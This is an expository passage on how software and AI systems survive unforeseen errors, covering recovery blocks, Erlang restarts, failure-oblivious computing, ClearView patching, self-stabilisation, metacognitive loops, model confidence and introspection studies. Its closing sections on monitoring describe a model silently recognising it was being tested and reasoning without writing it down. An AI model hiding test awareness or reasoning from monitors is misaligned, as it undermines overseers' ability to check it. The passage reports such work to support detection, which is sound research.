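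The votes all came from one model, so they could be wrong on the same moves. In an early trial, the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none wrong both times. But in the full run some moves were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Unusually long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

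In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, versions from a single model gained little from voting. Voting probably helped more with the puzzle because a model that is given the strategy and asked for a single move is mainly prone to slips, while a model writing a whole program can also misunderstand the task. Slips vary from one attempt to the next, so no move went wrong in half or more of the attempts for long. The researchers who used the puzzle chose it to test how reliably a model can carry out instructions, and they supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the votes would probably have agreed on the wrong moves.

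## How can a program carry on after an error it was not written to handle?

Voting hides a wrong answer only while most versions are right. On Ariane 5, both guidance units made the same error, and their designers had prepared only one response, to shut down. A program can also return to an earlier state and try another method, restart the part that broke, ignore the error, or repair the damage. The programmer doesn't have to foresee the particular bug for any of these to work, but does need other knowledge in advance, such as how to recognise a bad result or which state is safe to start from.

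### Going back and trying another way

In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, first published in 1975, Randell (1978) wanted programs to survive design errors left in finished software, not just occasional hardware malfunctions. His method is the *recovery block*. The program saves its state, runs its main procedure, and applies an *acceptance test*, a run-time check of whether the result is good enough to use. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternative procedure.

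Suppose the hospital robot has a new route planner that finds short routes and an old one that is slow but simple. Before planning, the program saves its map, its position and its list of deliveries. It runs the new planner and checks that the route starts where the robot is, ends at the right ward, and avoids the stairs. If the route fails a check, the program restores the saved data, in case the new planner damaged it, and runs the old planner, without anyone needing to know why the new one failed.

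The acceptance test is usually the hard part. Avižienis points out that a voter can apply one general rule to any kind of output, but designers must write a separate acceptance test for each service. The quality of the test also matters more than the quality of the alternative. Suppose each planner gives a bad route 1% of the time, independently of the other, and the test catches three bad routes in four and never rejects a good one. The robot then follows a bad route about once in 400 trips. A perfect second planner would barely change this, because nearly all of these routes come from the first planner and pass the test. If the test caught 99% of bad routes, the robot would follow one only about once in 10,000 trips. The test can catch only the problems its designer thought of, so it might accept a route through an operating theatre.

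Restoring the saved state undoes changes in the program's memory, but not in the world. The program can't unspill soup or take back a message. Messages are a particular problem when several programs save their states at different times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The robot saves its state |
| 9:01 | The robot sends a message to the lift |
| 9:02 | The lift saves its state |
| 9:03 | The lift replies |
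| 9:04 | The robot saves its state |
| 9:05 | The robot sends another message |
| 9:06 | The robot detects an error |

The robot goes back to 9:04. At that point it had not yet sent the 9:05 message, but the lift has already received it, so the lift must go back to 9:02. That cancels the lift's reply, which the robot had received before 9:04, so the robot must go back to 9:00. This cancels the robot's original message, so the lift must go back to the beginning. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper named this the "domino effect" and proposed "conversations" to prevent it. In a conversation, the programs save their states together, exchange messages only with each other, and move on only when all have passed their tests.

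### Restarting the part that failed

A recovery block requires someone to write a second method, whereas a restart runs the same method again from a clean state. Kuz explains in *Crashing for Reliability* that people often can't tell which part of a program's state is wrong or how to correct it, but they know that the state at start-up is good. But a restart stops the service for a while, and the program loses its good data along with the bad.

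The programming language Erlang, which came out of research on telephone systems that began in 1981, handles unforeseen errors by restarting the part of the program that failed. In *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003) assumes that large telephone programs contain errors however carefully people test them, and looks for ways to build reliable systems from faulty software. Running extra copies of the software does not help, because each copy contains the same errors. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, so a faulty one can't overwrite another's data. When a process meets a situation it has no instructions for, it stops. A supervisor, a separate process that starts, stops and monitors the others, then starts a new one in its place.

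The supervisor also needs a rule for when restarting isn't working. An example in Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* guide allows one restart in five seconds. If the process fails again within that time, the supervisor shuts down everything under it and then itself. A higher supervisor can then restart a larger part of the system, which may clear bad data that the smaller restart left in place.

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) goes further and removes the ordinary way of shutting a program down. The only way to stop a crash-only program is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure. This can even be faster than a normal restart. In the paper's casual comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and start again, but 48 seconds to come back after a crash. The main benefit is that recovery code runs at every start. In other systems it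 normally runs only in rare emergencies, so its bugs stay hidden.

For this to be safe, designers must prepare the whole system:

- The off switch works from outside and uses none of the component's own code, which may be what is broken.
- Components keep all important data in separate stores, such as databases, that can themselves survive a crash.
- Every call to another component has a time limit, so a component that hangs looks the same as one that has crashed.
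- Each request carries everything needed to process it, including whether it is safe to repeat. "Set the number of bowls to 3" is safe to repeat, but "add one bowl" is not, unless the request has a serial number that exposes duplicates.

The designers don't need to know why a component failed. Candea notes in his thesis that the exact cause is often unknown and rebooting is the only cure. They don't even need to be sure that it failed, because restarting a healthy component does little harm if it takes less than a second, as it did in their prototype. When faults were deliberately introduced, the prototype completed 78% more requests than a version that could not restart individual components. The designers also suggest restarting components before they run out of memory, which might have saved Gribble's leaking cluster if its machines had been restarted in turn.

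Candea and Fox expect some loss of speed, and their method suits Internet services with many short requests better than long calculations. If every waiting component repeats its request as soon as a restarted component comes back, the load may crash that component again, so the system has to spread the requests out. A time limit catches a component that stops answering, but not one that keeps giving wrong answers. For wrong answers, Candea and Fox recommend voting among three copies, which brings back the problem of bugs that the copies share.

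Chaos testing is another way to exercise recovery code. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (Monperrus, 2017) gives the example of Netflix, which uses a program that randomly crashes some of its servers. In 1975 two researchers proposed inserting imaginary "ghost planes" into an air traffic control system to see whether they landed safely. As Monperrus acknowledges, the method causes some failures, so engineers have to weigh that harm against what they learn.

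### Ignoring the error

Restarting a program doesn't help if the cause of the error is still there afterwards. For example, the email program Pine once had a bug in how it listed senders' names. It put a backslash before certain characters but did not always reserve enough memory for the longer text. A message whose sender's name had many of these characters crashed Pine while it was loading the mailbox. The message was still there after a restart, so Pine crashed again. The user had to remove the name from the mail file with another program.

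In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues describe a compiler they built for the C language that adds a check to memory accesses. If a program tries to write outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, the added code discards the value. If it tries to read from outside that memory, the added code supplies an invented value. The program continues running in both cases.

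The invented values run through the small whole numbers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often because programs use them most. The values have to vary because some loops end only when they read a particular one. The file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of its data for a slash, and would have searched forever if no invented value had matched the code for a slash.

The researchers compiled five widely used programs with known memory errors. They compared versions that stopped at the first illegal access with versions that carried on:

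| Program | Cause of the error | Version that stops | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (email) | Unusual sender's name | Exits while loading the mailbox | Shortens the name in the list |
| Apache (web server) | Web address with too many parts to record | Loses one process and replaces it | Answers correctly |
| Sendmail (mail delivery) | Crafted address | Fails at start-up, from another memory error | Rejects the address as too long |
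| Midnight Commander (files) | Links in an archive | Exits | Shows the links as broken |
| Mutt (email) | Unusual folder name | Exits before the user can do anything | Reports that the folder does not exist |

In Pine, users could not tell that the name had been shortened, because the list shows only the start of a long name anyway and different code displays the full name when the user opens the message. In Mutt, the error turned into one that the program already handled. Mutt reserved twice the length of a folder's name, plus one byte, for a converted version, but the conversion can make a name up to 7/3 times as long. A 30-byte name could need 70 bytes when Mutt had reserved only 61. The modified program cut the name short and requested a folder that did not exist. The mail server refused the request, and Mutt's ordinary error handling dealt with the refusal.

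Restarting did work for Apache, which keeps a pool of processes and replaces any that die. But when the researchers flooded it with harmful requests, the version that carried on after errors served ordinary visitors about 5.7 times as fast as the one that kept replacing processes. The researchers also ran their group's website on the version that carried on for nine months and noticed no odd behaviour.

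Rinard and colleagues attribute these results to short "error propagation distances". A server handles each request almost separately, so an invented value in one request rarely affects the next. The researchers chose the programs because they had known memory errors, and much of the testing was their own daily use. The study therefore shows that carrying on can work, but it does not establish how often it does.

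The method would work badly in the hospital robot. If the program read a speed from just beyond the end of its list of measurements, the invented value might be 0, and the program would then run as if the robot were standing still. Rinard and colleagues expect similar trouble in numerical programs, where one wrong number can affect the whole calculation. They also worry about a "bystander effect", in which programmers take less care because they expect the recovery mechanism to catch their mistakes. This resembles the Titanic effect that De Millo and colleagues feared from proofs. Rinard and colleagues suggest banning the method during development, when a crash helps people find the bug.

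Sometimes carrying on is much worse than stopping. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes in August 2012. The firm had reused an old software switch for a new function and updated every server except one. When staff turned the switch on, that server ran the outdated code and issued millions of wrong trades. A character in Petricek's imagined classroom discussion argues that Erlang would have prevented this. The programmers would have added a new kind of message, the old server would have crashed on receiving it, and the other servers would have gone on trading. This is plausible, but it assumes that the programmers, who had reused an old switch, would not also have reused an old message.

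Knight Capital's server could have stopped without harm, at least for a while, but stopping does not solve the problem for an aircraft's autopilot in flight. The choice between stopping and carrying on can also differ between parts of one machine. The hospital robot can keep running its menu screen with a garbled word, but if its braking program fails, a separate circuit should apply the brakes.

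### Staying within an envelope

A program that hits an unforeseen error can keep running within set limits instead of crashing or continuing unchecked. In *Building Resilient Systems Using Acceptability-Oriented Computing*, Rinard asks developers to define an "acceptability envelope", a few simple properties that must hold even when the program is otherwise wrong. Separate code then watches for violations and corrects them.

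His example is a small program that stores numbers under names. It should return 0 for a name that is not stored, but a bug makes it return 2 for a deleted name after a certain sequence of commands. The user has stored only 10, 11 and 12. A filter outside the program records the smallest and largest numbers stored and replaces any answer outside that range with 0, which is correct here. The filter would have let the error through if the bug had produced 11, so it is useful only when the original program is mostly right.

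The same approach can repair data inside a program. Rinard's program keeps its entries in chains, where each entry gives the location of the next. Another bug can make a chain loop back on itself, so a search never ends. A repair procedure follows each chain and cuts any link that leads back to an entry it has already visited. If the program has run out of space for new entries, the procedure deletes an old one. The user may lose some data, but the rest remains available.

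The developer has to know what acceptable answers and sound data look like, but not which bugs might corrupt them. An envelope, like a voter's rule for when two answers agree, is a partial specification. An engineer could prove that the small filter enforces it even if the large program cannot be proved correct. But Rinard warns that successful repairs hide errors, so a system may end up mostly broken with nobody fixing it. The repair procedure therefore records everything it changes. He considers the problem a matter of discipline among maintainers, because no technique can make them read the record.

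### Learning the envelope from normal behaviour

Developers may not know which properties to enforce, especially in a program that someone else wrote. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) presents ClearView, a system that learns these properties from normal runs of the program and then uses them to generate patches without human help.

One of the bugs it repaired, in the web browser Firefox, made the browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The instruction that copies the text interpreted the negative number as a huge positive one and overwrote memory, which let an attacker run code. ClearView dealt with it in these steps:

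1. While Firefox loaded ordinary pages, ClearView learned that this length was always at least 1.
2. At the first attack, a monitor detected that Firefox was about to run code from an illegal place, and stopped the browser.
3. ClearView added checks of the rules it had learned about nearby code. During the next two attacks, it found that the rule about the length was broken.
4. It installed a patch that sets the length to 1 whenever it is lower.
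5. At the fourth attack, Firefox kept running, so ClearView kept the patch. If the browser had crashed, ClearView would have tried another one.

In 2008 the US defence research agency DARPA hired a security company to attack Firefox while ClearView was protecting it. The company's eleven engineers had ClearView's source code and documentation, and created attacks on ten bugs. ClearView blocked all ten and produced working patches for seven. After the exercise, the researchers got it to patch two more by letting it examine more of the program in one case and giving it more examples of normal behaviour in the other. It could not patch the last bug, which involved a sum of several lengths, because it could learn only simpler kinds of rule.

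ClearView took an average of 4.9 minutes from the first attack to produce a successful patch, compared with an average of 28 days for developers to produce and distribute one. The attackers compared the patched and original browsers on 57 ordinary web pages and found no difference. They also could not get ClearView to install a patch when there was no attack.

These results are impressive, but the researchers had prepared ClearView with twelve web pages that exercised parts of Firefox related to known weaknesses. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of how ClearView would handle bugs in unexpected places. Its monitors also detect only certain memory errors and illegal jumps, so they would not have detected a browser displaying the wrong bank balance. With every monitor on, pages took three times as long to load.

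A program that survives an attack may still be incorrect. When the text length was negative, the developers' fix reported an error and skipped the copy, while ClearView's patch copied one character and continued. But for a bug in an image format, the developers removed the feature, whereas ClearView's patch let Firefox show the image after the researchers changed ClearView's settings.

AI systems that read and write code could go beyond ClearView's fixed list of rules and repairs, for example by writing the missing check on a sum of lengths or changing code far from the point of failure. They would still need a way to tell a repair from a patch that only removes the symptom. Deleting a feature also stops attacks on it, so a fair success rate for any automatic repairer has to account for the ordinary uses that its patches break.

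### Recovering from any state

All of these methods except failure-oblivious computing depend on a saved state, a clean start or a description of sound data, and none comes with a proof that the system will recover. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, showed that such a proof is possible. He called a system *self-stabilising* if it always reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in.

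Suppose three robots share a narrow corridor, and a robot may enter only when it has a token. The robots form a ring, and each has a counter that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Nobody hands over an actual token. Each robot works out whether it has one by comparing its counter with that of the robot before it:

- Robot 0 has a token if its counter equals robot 2's. To pass the token on, it adds one to its counter, going from 3 back to 0.
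- Robot 1 has a token if its counter differs from robot 0's. To pass the token on, it copies robot 0's counter.
- Robot 2 follows the same rule as robot 1, but compares its counter with robot 1's and copies that.

A state is legitimate if exactly one robot has a token. If all the counters are 0, only robot 0 has one. It changes its counter to 1, which gives the token to robot 1, and so on around the ring. Now suppose a power surge changes the counters to 2, 0 and 2, so that all three robots have tokens:

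| Move | Counters of robots 0, 1 and 2 | Robots with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted start | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Robot 0 adds one | 3, 0, 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Robot 2 copies robot 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 copies robot 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 2 |
| Robot 2 copies robot 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Robot 0 adds one | 0, 3, 3 | 1 |

The ring is legitimate again after two moves and stays that way. The counters have 64 possible combinations, 36 of them illegitimate. Checking all 36 shows that the ring always recovers within two moves, whichever robot moves first.

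Dijkstra left out the proof, but the idea is short and also works for larger rings. Robots 1 and 2 can only copy, so new values come only from robot 0. They can't go on copying forever without a new value, so robot 0 must keep moving. Robots 1 and 2 hold at most two of the four values, so robot 0 eventually counts to a value that neither of them has. Robot 0 can't move again until that value has travelled through robot 1 to robot 2. By then all three counters are equal, and only robot 0 has a token.

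The same rules that pass the token in normal use also remove extra tokens, so the robots recover without detecting an error or tracking whether they are recovering, and there is no separate recovery code to go wrong. In terms of E, S ⊢ R, the designer has removed from E any assumption about the starting state. The proof therefore covers every cause of corrupted counters, including causes nobody has imagined, which is the kind of robustness Sussman wants.

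The designer still has to know which states are legitimate and find rules that lead to them, which is difficult for most programs. The theorem also assumes that the rules themselves are intact, that every robot keeps running, and that nothing corrupts the counters again before the ring has recovered. A bug that corrupted them every second could keep the ring from ever settling. The theorem guarantees only that the ring will recover, not that it is safe in the meantime. In the corrupted start above, all three robots have permission to enter the corridor at once, so they still need brakes and sensors to avoid collisions.

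## Can a system notice trouble that nobody told it to look for?

Dijkstra's robots recover without detecting an error, but few systems can run on rules that simple, and most must detect a problem before they can respond. An acceptance test checks only one kind of result. *Self-monitoring* is broader, because the system compares its own state and results with the expected ones and treats a large difference as a sign of trouble, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

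### Note, assess, guide

Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, call brittleness arguably the most important problem in AI. Their remedy is the *metacognitive loop*, in which a system keeps expectations about its actions and general performance. When something violates an expectation, the system notes the anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response into place.

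They give two examples of machines that needed such a loop. A driverless vehicle in a DARPA contest came up against a fence that its sensors could not detect, so it kept trying to drive forward. An expectation that driving forward changes the vehicle's position would have exposed the problem, without any knowledge of fences. In the second example, controllers told a satellite to turn and look at something away from Earth but forgot to include a command to turn back. They could not send one afterward because the satellite's dish now pointed the wrong way. With an expectation of regular contact with Earth, the satellite could have treated the long silence as an anomaly.

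The loop can also help a program understand people, as it did in one that took orders about trains. Suppose a user typed "Send the Boston train to New York" when there were two trains in Boston, and the program sent the wrong one. The user would type "No, send the Boston train to New York". An older version responded by sending the same train again. The version with the loop noted the contradiction, assessed it as a probable mistake about which train the user meant, and sent the other one.

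Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, argue that a system can monitor itself more easily than it can monitor the world, because the world is too big to model and nobody knows beforehand which parts of it will matter. A system has only a few performance measures, and its designers know them. A change in the world that matters should show up in those measures.

This would suit the hospital robot. Full braking slows it at about 5.9 m/s² on a floor with μ = 0.6, but at only about 2.0 m/s² on the mopped floor. If the robot measured this difference, it could limit its speed to 1.4 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within half a metre on the wet floor. It would not need to identify water as the cause. But it would detect the problem only by skidding, so it should test its brakes in an open corridor before it has to stop for a wall.

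### A grid whose rewards change

Anderson and Oates's group tested the loop on programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Each program moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. For every square s and action a, it kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to which that action would lead. After each step it updated the estimate by the rule

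Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and max Q(s′, b) is its highest estimate for any action b from the next square, s′. The researchers set α, the speed of learning, to 0.5, and γ, which makes later rewards count for less, to 0.9. If the program expected 10 from a step but received −10 and expected no later rewards, its estimate for that step would fall to 0. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it chose an action at random.

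A program like this already adapts to change, though slowly, because new information spreads back through the grid one square at a time. The experiment tested whether the loop would speed this up. After 10,000 turns, the researchers changed the rewards without warning, for example from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10, and let the program continue for another 10,000 turns. They tried 22 such changes and ran each one 20 times. This table gives the average reward after the change, as a share of the best possible:

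| Version | What it did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | Kept learning as before | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | Started again from nothing after three unexpected rewards in a row | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | Also reacted to long waits and falling averages | 0.546 |
| Sensitive loop with extra exploring | Acted mostly at random for 2,000 turns instead of starting again | 0.510 |
| Sophisticated loop | Judged how serious the change was, then started again or explored more | 0.567 |

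The best version scored 7% higher than the program without a loop. The benefit was much larger when the two rewards swapped signs. When they changed from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, the simple loop did harm, because it threw away a plan that was still nearly right. The sensitive loop overreacted to minor problems and sometimes went through three or four plans in one run. The sophisticated loop gave each anomaly points for seriousness and started again only if three anomalies totaled more than seven. Overall, these refinements improved performance more than adding the simple loop had.

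The ranking also depends on which turns are counted. The version that explored most had the lowest score overall, but in the last 2,000 turns it reached 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the program without a loop. The overall averages depend too on how many large and small changes the researchers chose to include. The task made anomalies easy to recognise, because each reward had a fixed value and any different value proved that something had changed. Anderson and colleagues see no reason in principle why the loop would not work with rewards that vary by chance, but it would then have to distinguish real changes from random variation.

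The loop was also slow to detect improvements, because missing an opportunity does not violate any expectation. Suppose a corner that used to give −10 now gives 10. The program has learned to avoid that corner, so it can discover the change only by accident. Even from the square next to it, the chance of a random step into the corner is 5% times one in four, or 1.25% per turn.

### A few strategies for any surprise

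Anderson and colleagues also propose that "a limited number" of strategies will be enough for the vast majority of problems. A system can try again, relearn, ask for help, move to a safe state, work on something else, or do nothing if the anomaly is small. None of these strategies is tied to a particular cause, so a short list can apply to an unlimited range of anomalies.

But a strategy can apply to an anomaly without solving it. Asking for help works only if someone can hear the request and knows what to do, and the satellite had no one like that. Trying again is harmless for a route planner but could be lethal for a radiation machine. An autopilot has no safe state to wait in. The grid experiment tested two main responses, starting again and exploring more, to one kind of change, so it is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that a system which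 knows something is wrong can usually do better than one that carries on regardless.

This kind of monitoring works only if the robot has the right expectations. The robot that cannot detect a glass wall will have no warning until it hits one. Slow changes are also a problem. If the robot updates its expected braking after every stop, it will never flag brakes that wear a little each day. If it never updates, it may keep flagging harmless changes, such as new tyres. The monitor can also be faulty. A bad speed sensor can make good brakes look weak, and a sensor stuck at the expected value can hide a real fault.

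### Most alarms about rare trouble are false

If trouble is rare enough, most of the alarms from even a very accurate monitor will be false. Suppose one case in 10,000 is an anomaly, and the monitor detects 99% of anomalies but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal cases. In a million cases, it will detect 99 of the 100 anomalies and raise 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 normal cases. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms will be real.

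In general, if anomalies have probability p, and the monitor detects a share d of them and raises false alarms in a share f of normal cases, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Raising d to 100% would barely change the result. Lowering f helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

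According to Anderson and colleagues, a monitor is worth having if D × V > F × I, where D is the number of real detections, V the value of each, F the number of false alarms and I the loss from each. In this example F is 101 times D, so the value of catching a real anomaly must be more than 101 times the loss from a false alarm. That is plausible if the robot responds to an alarm by slowing down for a few seconds, but less so if it calls out an engineer. A robot that checked itself once a second would raise 36 false alarms an hour, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

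A system can wait for several anomalies in a row before responding, as the programs on the grid did. If false alarms are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1%, three in a row will happen one time in a million. But they are not independent if a loose wire in a sensor causes all three. Waiting also takes time, and the robot may reach the wall before its third skid.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

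Poor performance is a late warning, because the system has to act before it can detect a bad result. A learned model can sometimes give an earlier warning by detecting that an input is unlike its training examples.

Suppose the robot's camera feeds an image classifier that gives a score to each of three classes, wall, person and trolley. To turn the scores into probabilities, the classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A simple monitor could raise an alarm whenever the highest probability is low. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so this monitor would miss an image for which every score is unusually low. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the total itself. With the sign chosen so that a higher number means a more familiar input, the rule for scores f₁ to fₙ is

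S(x) = log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^fₙ)

Some invented scores show the difference:

| Image | Scores for wall, person, trolley | Highest probability | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary wall | 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | 10.0 |
| A trolley against a wall | 9, 1, 9 | 50% | 9.7 |
| An object missing from the training images | 5, −3, −4 | 99.95% | 5.0 |

The classifier has low confidence in its label for the second image, even though the image is familiar. It labels the third a wall with very high confidence, and only the low value of S signals a problem. To set a threshold, engineers can run the classifier on familiar images kept out of training and choose a value that S exceeds for 95% of them. The monitor will then raise false alarms on about 5% of familiar images. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 500 will be real, even if the monitor catches every unfamiliar image.

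The rule works to the extent that training raises the scores for images like the training images. But nothing keeps the scores low for all other images, so a network can give a very high score to an image unlike any it was trained on.

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without restrictions on what the unfamiliar inputs may be, no algorithm can reliably learn to detect them from familiar examples. Suppose, for example, that a closed glass door looks to the camera exactly like an open corridor. The best rule accepts every such image in a hospital without glass doors, but rejects them in a hospital where most of them show glass doors. If the training images come from before anyone installed the doors, they are the same in both hospitals, so any rule the algorithm learns from them will be wrong in one. Fang and colleagues also identified narrower settings in which learning is possible.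 An engineer who knows roughly what kinds of novelty to expect can do better, but those kinds are then no longer wholly unforeseen.

### Does stated confidence reveal mistakes?

People can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer. The number it gives is useful as a warning only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. This is different from being *calibrated*, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have one property without the other. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

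ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

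Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that always claimed certainty and was wrong on 37% of the questions. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

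A good score on one test may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a chart-reading quiz, and two of them stated almost the same average confidence but had quite different accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and got 84.3% of the answers right, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% and got 97.1% right.

Sánchez also asked models from six companies financial questions, giving them either only the documents they needed or a folder that also contained irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell from 83–89% to 68–81% with the full folder, and the models' stated confidence did not fully reveal which answers were wrong. The study used only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that several conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers.

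Two other studies give reasons for caution. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested the narrow task of guessing an author's age, confidence gave no useful information about correctness for five of six leading models. For some, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the way people ask also matters. One model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to choose a number.

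Training may explain part of the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while training that rewards good answers tends to make them overconfident. Newer models may do better, but anyone who wants to use a model's confidence as an alarm should first test that model on the intended task.

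### Can a model report that its own state is unusual?

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer, called its *activations*, is a long list of numbers. In experiments first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered these numbers and tested whether the model could tell. To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting list of numbers, v, to the activations, h, with a strength α:

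h′ = h + αv

Meanwhile he told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injecting the same concepts did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The ordinary Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would match that result about 37% of the time.

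Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a smaller one, Gemma 3 27B, at different stages of training. The detection rates for Qwen and Llama are those at the best layer, and leave out garbled answers:

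| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma, before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma, after that training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before its training as an assistant, Gemma said "yes" about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers were useless for detecting injections. The setup in the last row would still be a poor monitor for rare trouble, despite the apparent improvement. If one case in 10,000 were an anomaly, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. In the same study, a small trained adjustment worked better, raising detection by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

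The models were much better at detecting an injection than at identifying it. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and 75% of its wrong answers were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. The way the question was set up may also have caused some detections. The researchers found little sign that injections made the models answer "yes" to questions in general, but Qwen did agree with some false claims when the set-up resembled the one about injected thoughts. With an injection at one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the models detected something, because at the best layers the models reported injections more often than they agreed with any of these false claims.

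Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the models could choose between an odd prompt, an injected thought and neither, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may just be responding to anything irregular.

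That is a serious objection to the claim that models inspect their own states, but less serious for a metacognitive loop, which can note an anomaly from a general sense that something is irregular. The loop is weaker at assessment, because a model that can't tell an odd prompt from tampering, and attributes every anomaly to apples, has little basis for choosing a response.

The models also depended heavily on a hint about what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Gemma and Qwen also detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when nobody explained the experiment. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly always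 denied an injection, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model may contain a signal of a problem that it does not report unless someone asks in the right way.

### Reading the activity from outside

An outside monitor can look for that warning without asking the model. Many monitors read a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Written reasoning may also become less useful. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at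 solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that read the model's activations directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn a language model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the model's state. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method to find cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

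For unforeseen trouble, this method has an advantage over a detector built to recognise one thing, such as lying, because nobody has to choose the categories beforehand. A person or another model must still decide which descriptions are worrying. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

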